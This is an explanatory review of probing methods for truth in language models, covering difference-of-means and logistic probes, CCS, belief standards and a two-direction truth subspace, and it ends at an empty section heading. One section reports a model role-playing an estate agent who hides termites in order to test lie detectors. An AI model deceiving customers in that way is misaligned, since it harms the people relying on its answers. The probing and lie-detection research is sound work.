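# Whether probes can find truth, context and self-reference inside language models

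## Probes, interventions and what each can show

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal states carry. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the numbers it computes along the way, and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the input from those numbers alone. The method spread through language research from about 2015, when researchers mostly studied grammatical properties such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's tense. They have since applied it to more ambitious questions about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These include whether a model's internal states indicate that a statement is true, what the text so far has established, and which messages are the model's own.

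*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) points out that a language model sometimes outputs a falsehood because it has no better information, and sometimes outputs one that it apparently had the information to reject. These cases look the same from the outside. A probe that really detected truth could tell them apart, which is a practical reason for interest in such probes. However, knowing what a probe's score proves is much harder than training the probe.

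### What there is to read

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. The attention step brings information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the vector for "bat" can lose its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. The feed-forward step is a small neural network (an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) that transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

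Layers add to the vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. For layer 12, say:

activation after layer 12 = activation after layer 11 + attention output of layer 12 + MLP output of layer 12

An activation is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

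An activation with 5,000 entries is a point in a space of 5,000 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Researchers look for directions because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. To project an activation onto a direction, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products, which gives a single score. They hope this score measures how strongly the activation encodes some feature, meaning a property of the input or of the model's state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat this "linear representation hypothesis" as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including features spread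 across several interacting subspaces.

### Fitting a probe by hand

Two methods for fitting probes recur in the work on truth. The difference of means subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and requires no optimisation. Logistic regression fits a direction w and an offset b. It converts the score w·x + b, where x is a statement's activation, into a probability that the statement is true, and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

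An invented model with two-dimensional activations can show how probes and interventions differ. In this model, making a statement true instead of false shifts its activation by (2, 0), and making it about a city instead of numbers shifts it by (3, 3).

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score on (2, 0) | Score on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven is larger than two | true | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
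| Two is larger than seven | false | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Paris is in France | true | (5, 3) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain | false | (3, 3) | 6 | 0 |

The mean of the true activations is (3.5, 1.5) and the mean of the false ones is (1.5, 1.5), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which is the truth direction we built in. Its scores are in the fourth column.

AUROC, the usual measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. The true statement scores higher in three of the four such pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.75. The exception is the pair in which the true number statement scores 4 and the false city statement scores 6. Guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, false statements tend to score higher than true ones, so a probe at 0.1 separates the two groups as well as one at 0.9, with the labels swapped.

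Logistic regression does better on these four points. When a straight line can separate the classes, as Marks and Tegmark explain, it converges on the direction that leaves the widest gap between them, which here is (1, −1). That direction ignores the topic altogether and gets an AUROC of 1. But it isn't the truth direction. It has swung away from (2, 0) in order to cancel the interference from topic. For a researcher who only wants to sort statements this is a gain. For one who wants to know where the model keeps truth, it's an error. Marks and Tegmark therefore take the difference of means as the direction and, when classifying data of the same kind as the training set, correct the scores with the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together within each class. (Our four points lie on two exact lines, so that matrix has no inverse. With a little scatter,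 the correction would tilt the boundary much as logistic regression does.)

The choice of probe affects accuracy less on real activations than the toy example suggests. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe, each trained on 80% of a set of true and false statements and tested on the rest. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, which directly searches for the widest gap, were the most accurate. Difference of means did reasonably well, and MLP probes, which can learn a curved boundary, did worse. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes a linear probe's boundary as a flat surface and the truth direction as the arrow perpendicular to it.

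Transfer, in which researchers apply a probe unchanged to a different kind of data, is a harder test than held-out statements of the same kind. Accuracy and AUROC can differ widely on the same transfer test. Fitting a difference of means to the two number statements alone gives (2, 0) again, with a natural cut-off at 2. Both city statements score above that cut-off, so the probe labels both true and its accuracy is 50%. Its AUROC on the city statements is still 1, because it scores the true statement above the false one.

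### Changing the activations

A probe only observes. To learn whether an activation affects the output, researchers edit it during a run and see what changes.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. Adding (2, 0) to the activation for "Paris is in Spain" moves it from (3, 3) to (5, 3), which is the invented model's activation for "Paris is in France". Adding (1, −1) instead moves it to (4, 2). The logistic regression probe would then score the statement as true, but the model produces nothing like this activation without steering. This is one reason to expect difference-of-means directions to steer better, and Marks and Tegmark report that theirs had the larger causal effect. A big enough push along almost any direction will change the output, so a steering result means little without a comparison push of equal size along a random direction.

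Erasure removes a direction from the activations by subtracting each activation's component along it. In the example, erasing (1, 0) puts the true and false statements on the same points. Erasing (1, −1) instead moves the true statements to (1, 1) and (4, 4) and leaves the false ones at (0, 0) and (3, 3), so a fresh probe along the diagonal still gets an AUROC of 0.75. Because one pass may leave information behind, Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe, projected its direction out, trained another on what remained, and repeated. Belinkov (2021) describes this procedure in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of probing.

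Activation patching, which requires no probe, copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Marks and Tegmark used it on LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta. Their prompt showed two labelled examples and then asked the model to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE. They first ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and stored every activation. Then they ran the Chicago prompt repeatedly, each time swapping in one stored activation, for one token at one layer, and measured how much the log-probability of TRUE rose relative to FALSE. Three groups of activations mattered: those over the city's name, those over the end of the statement and its full stop, and those at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers.

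Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for directions without labels. Part of the motivation is the superposition hypothesis, that models encode more features than their activations have dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from z. As Barez and colleagues describe, training penalises the squared error of the rebuilt activation, plus the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z multiplied by a constant that controls how sparse z is. Each entry of z has its own direction, which researchers can steer along or erase like any other. Someone still has to name each entry by inspecting the texts on which it is active, and may name it wrongly.

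### Decodable, correctly named, used

Suppose a probe separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.95. This score supports the claim that some property distinguishing the two is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations. It does not establish whether that property is truth or something that happens to accompany truth in the data, or whether the model uses the property to compute its output.

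Whether a property can be decoded from activations depends partly on the probe. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) observe that if an activation preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They trained probes to label English words with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. To measure how much of a score comes from the probe, they built a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels and keeping it fixed, so that "the" might count as a plural noun wherever it occurred. Because these labels don't depend on grammar, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

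Hewitt and Liang tested probes on part-of-speech tagging and on a control task that gave each word a random label. An MLP probe scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the MLP and 26.0 for the linear probe. The probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the MLP could have got most of its score by memorizing a label for each word. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed its score on the real task (97.2%) but cut its control score to 80.6%. A linear probe also scored 96.3% on activations from a network whose contextual layers had never been trained. A word's identity predicts its part of speech very well, so a high score is weak evidence that the network has learned any grammar.

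Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are trivial and unlike natural language. "Love", for example, has to be a noun everywhere or a verb everywhere, and the ideal solver only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task and so appeared to be the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the method's assumption that random labels cannot correspond to anything in the activations, so that success on them comes entirely from the probe.

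Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences, which is a further difficulty for truth probes. A workable approach seems to be to identify a shortcut that a probe could use and shuffle the labels in a way that preserves it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat the shuffled ones by an average AUROC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, a gap that position alone cannot explain.

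The obvious shortcut for a truth probe is to detect how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark found that for simple statements about where cities are, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement. With "not" added to the same statements, the correlation was −0.63. A probe trained only on the plain statements could be reading probability, and its score would not reveal this. Data that separates truth from the properties that usually accompany it can expose the problem, but only for properties someone has thought of.

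A probe can find a property that the model doesn't use, so use has to be tested separately for each property. As Belinkov stresses, the probe is trained separately from the model, and its score doesn't show how the model arrives at its output. He cites work by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some property, so that the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the activations. When Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical properties from a language model, high probe accuracy for a property did not reliably go with a large drop in performance. Giulianelli and colleagues did find evidence that a model used what a probe had found. When they used the probe's gradients to nudge activations, the model did better on examples designed to test whether verbs agreed with their subjects.

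Interventions don't show what a direction represents. In the Chicago experiment, patching the activation over the city's name changes the answer, probably because that activation encodes which city it is and the model then evaluates a different statement. The activation therefore has a causal effect on whether the model judges the statement true, but it does not represent truth.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

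In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for judging whether a direction that passes all these tests shows that the model believes the statement. Researchers can infer a person's beliefs from their choices, for instance by letting them choose between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. A language model cannot collect the dollar and may have no stable preferences, but researchers can inspect and edit its internals at will, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs there. They treat every condition as a matter of degree.

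The accuracy condition requires the beliefs a probe decodes to be reasonably accurate on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. If the beliefs are all-or-nothing, many of them should be true. If they are probabilities, they should do well on a strictly proper scoring rule, which rewards a forecaster most for reporting exactly the probability it holds. A direction that tracked what is true in some fictional world would fail, even if its scores were consistent. The condition covers only settled, checkable claims, so the test set should exclude questions such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. This restriction makes the condition weak on its own, because on such claims "true" coincides with "believed by most Westerners" and with "easy to verify online".

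The decoded beliefs must also be coherent. They must be logically consistent, or nearly so (if they are probabilities, they must obey the probability axioms). They must stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A probe that gives high scores to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" fails, and several early truth probes broke down on negated sentences. Coherence can be tested without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the two probabilities should add up to one.

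Uniformity requires one decoding scheme to work across subject matters. A direction fails if it works for comparing numbers but not for locating cities. It also fails if it separates true from false in both domains but with the sign flipped in one, because Herrmann and Levinstein count the flipped version as a different scheme. Researchers can apply a uniform probe to questions whose answers they don't know, which is where they need one.

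The use condition requires that the model tend to rely on the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a shopper who wants to save money and asks a model to choose between similar record players at $50 and $75. A researcher pushes the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the $75 player as the cheaper one, the representation was functioning as a belief. A direction fails the condition if the same push changes no answers on any task, even if a probe reads the direction perfectly. This is the hardest condition to test in general, because a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. For example, a model that informs people and a model that deceives them would both do better with truer beliefs, but their outputs would be quite different.

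These conditions apply to a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs should also be stable over time, for example as a prompt supplies new information.

Requiring all four is hard to defend, and Herrmann and Levinstein concede most of the case against it. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, meant to make the representation useful to people studying the model. They grant that a model that tracked truth one way for geography and another for arithmetic would have beliefs in some sense, though no single belief-like representation. They also allow that better tools could find order in what now looks piecemeal, so a model could fail the standard this year and pass it next year without changing, which is odd for a standard of belief. Many accounts of belief, including the decision-theoretic ones, don't require an internal representation at all.

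They reply that the standards serve practical aims, such as monitoring models and detecting deception. Those aims are a good reason to prefer a uniform representation, but not to deny that a model without one has beliefs. A failure of uniformity is better read as evidence against a single truth direction than as evidence that the model tracks no truths.

Requiring accuracy raises a similar worry. A model trained on carefully chosen falsehoods could hold false beliefs that were reasonable given its evidence, and a probe that read those beliefs correctly would score badly. Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring reasonable beliefs instead. They call this position tenable but reject it, mainly because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. They advise validating a method on questions the model should get right, and only then looking for systematically false beliefs. The second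 step depends on the probe still reading belief where the model is wrong, which accuracy on the earlier questions cannot guarantee.

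## How true and false statements separate inside a model

Researchers were training truth probes before anyone had written down standards for judging them. In the early work, one group would typically report a probe that worked, and another would find ordinary sentences on which it failed, often ones containing the word "not".

### A classifier that failed on negation

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected true and false statements on six topics, including animals and companies. They ran each statement through a model and trained a classifier on the activations. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes this classifier as a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, so it could learn a curved boundary. Azaria and Mitchell trained a separate classifier for each of five layers, from the 16th to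 the last (the 32nd), in the open-weight models OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-2-7B. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so memorising which claims about the training topics are true would not have helped.

The classifier's accuracy was high, which suggested that the activations encode truth in some form, but every training statement was affirmative. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) recounts that the classifier failed to generalize when Levinstein and Herrmann, the philosophers who proposed the four conditions for belief, tested it on statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it.

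One such feature might be the association between the things a sentence mentions. In "ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg", the company and the country are associated, and in a false version they aren't. A classifier that detected only this association would do well on every affirmative topic, including topics it had never seen. It would fail on negated statements, because adding "not" reverses the truth of a sentence without changing the association. Testing the classifier on a held-out affirmative topic could not reveal this problem.

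### Searching without labels

A further problem is that people supply the labels, so a labelled probe can be trained only on questions that people can already answer. In late 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

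CCS begins by turning each question into a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?" the pair is x⁺, the question followed by "Yes", and x⁻, the question followed by "No". The researcher records an activation for each. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, which has nothing to do with cats. To remove it, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability p, and training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

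consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both terms are needed because a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies only the consistency term, and one that outputs 0 for everything satisfies only the confidence term. Neither term determines which end of the direction is "true", because swapping the two probabilities in each pair leaves the sum of the two terms unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored the probe under whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

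The tests covered six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages exclude one model, T0, because its training had covered nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards one answer gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. On GPT-J, the only one of the six with the purely autoregressive design behind today's chatbots, CCS reached 61.7%, compared with 78.1% for logistic regression.

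Burns and colleagues tested misleading prompts by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting the models to answer it wrongly too. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS, applied to the same model's activations, went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations still distinguished right answers from wrong ones even though the outputs had become less reliable.

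Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, objected that a probe can minimise both terms by detecting any of many properties other than truth. Let h be 1 if a question has a given yes-or-no property, such as an even number of letters, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe outputs p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − h]² = 0, and the confidence term is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is always 0. In this example, the probe has the lowest possible loss but detects only whether the number of letters is even. Their second theorem shows that, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, any probe can be converted into one that has the same loss but produces an arbitrary classification.

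These theorems describe which probes would score well, but training might never find such a probe. A linear probe may be unable to express letter counts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The unsupervised methods had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to 50% after this change. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting point, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

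In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a random opinion, positive or negative, of each review. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion regardless of what the review said. This result is less clear-cut than the one with random words. If everyone copies Alice, her opinion is a sensible guess at how the text continues, so the probes may have found the answer the prompt leads a reader to expect. A probe trained on labelled data can also pick up this expected answer instead of the truth.

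The objection is to how CCS picks out a direction, and is no reason to think that models lack a direction for truth. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations, the largest split was by Alice's opinion, but positive and negative reviews still formed subgroups within each half. CCS had picked out the more prominent difference. Its logical terms may have contributed little even to the original results. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation by Emmons that principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, is 97–98% as effective as CCS when applied to the differences within contrast pairs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise identifies the weak assumption, which is that knowledge will be the most prominent difference left once the "Yes"/"No" difference is removed.

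### Truth and merely probable text

Marks and Tegmark used labelled statements simple enough that the LLaMA-2 models were very likely to understand them. Each set of statements followed one template. The main sets covered the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words, and comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Most had a counterpart that reversed the truth of each statement by adding "not" or changing "larger" to "smaller". Marks and Tegmark also joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". For the "and" set, they made each half true independently with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, so that the whole statement was true half the time.

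To control for text probability, Marks and Tegmark built 10,000 passages with no factual claim to assess. Each ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, according to LLaMA-13B. A probe trained on these passages can learn about probability but not about truth. It was accurate on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95. It did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones, such as the negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models linearly encode something relevant to truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

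The larger models separated true from false statements along a more general direction. In LLaMA-2-7B, number comparisons differed mainly in superficial features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. LLaMA-2-13B separated true from false comparisons, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In LLaMA-2-70B, both sets separated along a common direction. A similar change happened across the layers of the 13B model. The directions for city statements and their negations were opposed in early layers, became perpendicular in later ones, and eventually aligned.

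Marks and Tegmark explain this with two features, truth and something like close association. Association correlates with truth in statements like "Paris is in France", but negatively once "not" is added. The plots show opposite directions where association dominates and a common direction where truth does. If this is right, training on statements together with their opposites should make association useless to the probe and improve transfer, and transfer did improve. When the training statements were about cities, most of the gain came on negated translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also helped, although none of the other test sets resemble number comparisons. Probes trained on both kinds of comparison were over 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary in the 13B and 70B models, and it is hard to think of a surface feature that would work for both tasks.

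They then tested whether their directions change what the model outputs. The prompt gave two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to label. For false statements they added the probe's direction to the activations over the end of the statement, scaled so that the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one. For true statements they subtracted it. Their measure compares the model's average preference for TRUE over FALSE before and after:

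effect = (preference on edited false statements − preference on false statements) / (preference on true statements − preference on false statements)

An effect of 0 means the edit changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The reverse edit has the corresponding formula.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
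|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger and smaller | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Probable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

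A difference-of-means direction learned from statements about cities almost completely reversed the 13B model's labels on Spanish vocabulary. A direction found by logistic regression classified the translations about as well but had much less effect on this model.

The effect of the direction learned from probable text is harder to explain. This direction contains no information about truth as such, yet in the 13B model it turned false statements into "true" ones far more effectively than the direction learned from number comparisons (0.70 against 0.26). Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability nearly coincide on the translations used as test statements, but they leave the question open. On unnegated translations, pushing towards "probable" may have the same effect as pushing towards "true". Repeating the experiment on negated translations, where truth and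 probability diverge, would show which one the model responds to. The transfer tests are good evidence that the probes detect more than probability. The interventions show that the directions affect the output, but not yet which property is responsible.

### Two directions instead of one

Why should a probe trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, when a probe trained on both works on both? Bürger and colleagues answer with a simple model of the activations. For a statement with truth value τ (+1 if true, −1 if false) and polarity p (+1 if affirmative, −1 if negated),

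activation = mean + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

The mean is the average activation for statements on a given topic. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

Suppose the mean is zero, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2).

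| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score on (1, 2) | Score on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Affirmative, false | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Negated, true | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Negated, false | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A difference-of-means probe fitted to the affirmative statements gives (2, 4), which points in the direction (1, 2), or t_G + t_P. It separates affirmative statements perfectly. On negated ones, the false statement scores 3 and the true one −3, so the ranking is reversed and the AUROC is 0. If we fit the probe to all four statements, the true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the contributions of t_P cancel and the probe recovers t_G.

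The reversal occurs only if t_P is longer than t_G. If the two directions were perpendicular and equally long, negated statements would all score zero on t_G + t_P, and if t_P were shorter, the affirmative probe would rank them correctly. In the activations Bürger and colleagues measured, the affirmative probe mostly fails to separate true negated statements from false ones, and the clean reversal appears along t_P alone.

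The product τ·p is +1 whenever the sentence would be true with any "not" removed. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so τ·p = (−1)(−1) = +1, the same as for "Paris is in France". The direction t_P therefore encodes whether the underlying positive claim is true, which is very close to the "close association" feature that Marks and Tegmark had guessed at.

Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions by least squares to activations from layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, using equal numbers of statements from each of six topics. Along t_G, true and false statements of both polarities separated with an AUROC of 0.98. When they left one topic out of the fit and tested on it, t_P had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in the base version of LLaMA-3-8B and in chat models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2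 and Mistral families, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions, and it may have more. They averaged the activations of the true and of the false statements within each dataset, which removes most variation unrelated to truth, and ran PCA on the averages. The first two components explained over 60% of the remaining variation and closely matched t_G and t_P. Adding German translations, or statements joined with "and" or "or", produced no important third component. However, when they erased both directions from the training activations, true and false statements about cities remained separable, apparently because of features specific to that topic. When the training data included joined statements, a probe trained after the erasure even transferred to joined statements on other topics.

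A lie detector built from these results scores an activation on t_G and on another direction that marks only whether a statement is affirmative or negated, then applies logistic regression to the two scores. The second score is included because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs. On unseen topics the detector was 93.9% accurate, no better than ordinary logistic regression at 94.6%.

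The detector's advantage appeared when the model itself produced the falsehoods. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct role-played 26 scenarios, each in two versions, one with an incentive to lie and one without. In one scenario, it played an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. Bürger judged 49 of its replies to be clear lies and 55 to be clearly truthful. The detector, trained only on simple factual statements, classified 93.8% of these replies correctly, compared with 90.5% for a difference of means, 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS.

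These replies are a weaker test of truth than they might seem. The prompt states that the house has termites, so a feature for contradicting the text above would also flag the lie. The lies also presumably came mostly from the prompts with an incentive, so differences between prompts may have helped the detector. In September 2026, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, published a harder test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and applied eight earlier probes. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came under the same persona prompt, which removes any help from differences between prompts.

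### Why training might produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model trained to predict the next token separates true from false because doing so helps with prediction. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, a model that detects a falsehood can lower its confidence in the true continuation of the next claim.

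They looked for such clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were labeled certainly false. Two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because the labels record how the text presents an event. If an article accurately reported that a strike did not take place, the strike would count as a "false" event.

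Their toy version of the idea uses sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. A model can predict the last token better if it infers from the first pair whether the attributes are correct or random. As the number of possible attributes grows, the gain approaches the binary entropy of ρ, which is one bit at ρ = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

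The model has one layer. Each token has one coordinate as an input and another as a predicted output, and each position also has a coordinate. Attention takes an equally weighted average over the tokens so far. Training adjusts only the matrix that determines what each token contributes to that average. Layer normalisation then divides the activation by its length, and the prediction comes from the output coordinates.

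After training, a subject such as France adds a positive amount to the output coordinate for Paris, its memorised attribute, and a negative amount to its own input coordinate. An attribute such as Paris adds a positive amount to the input coordinate for France and a negative amount to its own output coordinate. These contributions cancel if the sequence starts "France, Paris". If it starts "France, Madrid", the negative entries for France and Madrid remain, as do the positive entries for Spain and Paris, so the activation vector is longer after a false statement.

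A linear probe cannot read this before normalisation. Each token's contribution is simply added in, so the scores for "France, Paris" and "Spain, Madrid" must add up to the same total as those for "France, Madrid" and "Spain, Paris". No cut-off could put both true pairs above it and both false pairs below. Normalisation changes that. Some entries, such as the one for position, are the same in both cases, and dividing by a greater length makes them smaller. If every contribution has size 1 and the positions contribute nothing to the average, the activation over "Italy" works out as follows:

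| Sequence so far | Squared length | Position entry after normalisation | Score for Rome | Highest other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris, Italy | 14/9 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0 |
| France, Madrid, Italy | 2 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.24 (Paris) |

A cut-off of 0.75 on the position entry now separates true pairs from false ones, so the model has a linear truth direction. The model also makes Rome clearly the most likely prediction after a true pair, but gives Rome and Paris equal probability after a false one.

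"True" here means only that the attribute is the one most often paired with the subject in training. If a model learned this way from texts that repeat a popular misconception, it would encode the misconception as true.

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained every part of a one-layer model, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. The model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. The truth encoding appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident of the correct attribute after a false pair. A higher ρ delayed the encoding, but it still appeared at ρ = 0.999. It never appeared when there were no false sequences. The same two phases occurred when they trained small but otherwise ordinary transformers on English sentences about real facts, paired so that both were true or both were false.

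Large pretrained models fit the hypothesis in some respects. In LLaMA-3-8B, the correct answer in a statement about which language someone speaks was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear probe separated true from false versions of such statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. Adding the difference of means at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. Showing that this effect is specific to that direction would require a comparison with random vectors of the same size.

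Ravfogel and colleagues also examined checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open-weight model. They put four true or four false statements before a final one and trained a probe to tell whether the preceding statements were true or false. At step 3,000 the model completed 24% of the facts correctly and the probe's AUROC was 0.59. By step 20,000 the figures were 66% and 0.75, and at the end of training they were 88% and 0.83. Memorisation rose first and fastest, as in the toy model, but the truth signal grew gradually and began to rise before memorisation had levelled off. They found no sign that layer normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up over many layers. They present their mechanism as one way a truth direction could arise, and it is still unknown how one arises in large pretrained models.

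## One truth direction or several

The early truth probes transferred mostly between sets of short factual statements, such as those about cities and Spanish words. Researchers disagree about whether the same direction also separates correct from incorrect exam answers, calculations and summaries. Some report that one probe works across many tasks, while others report that each task has its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the rest. This matters because people may most need a probe for questions that look nothing like its training data.

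### Evidence for broad transfer

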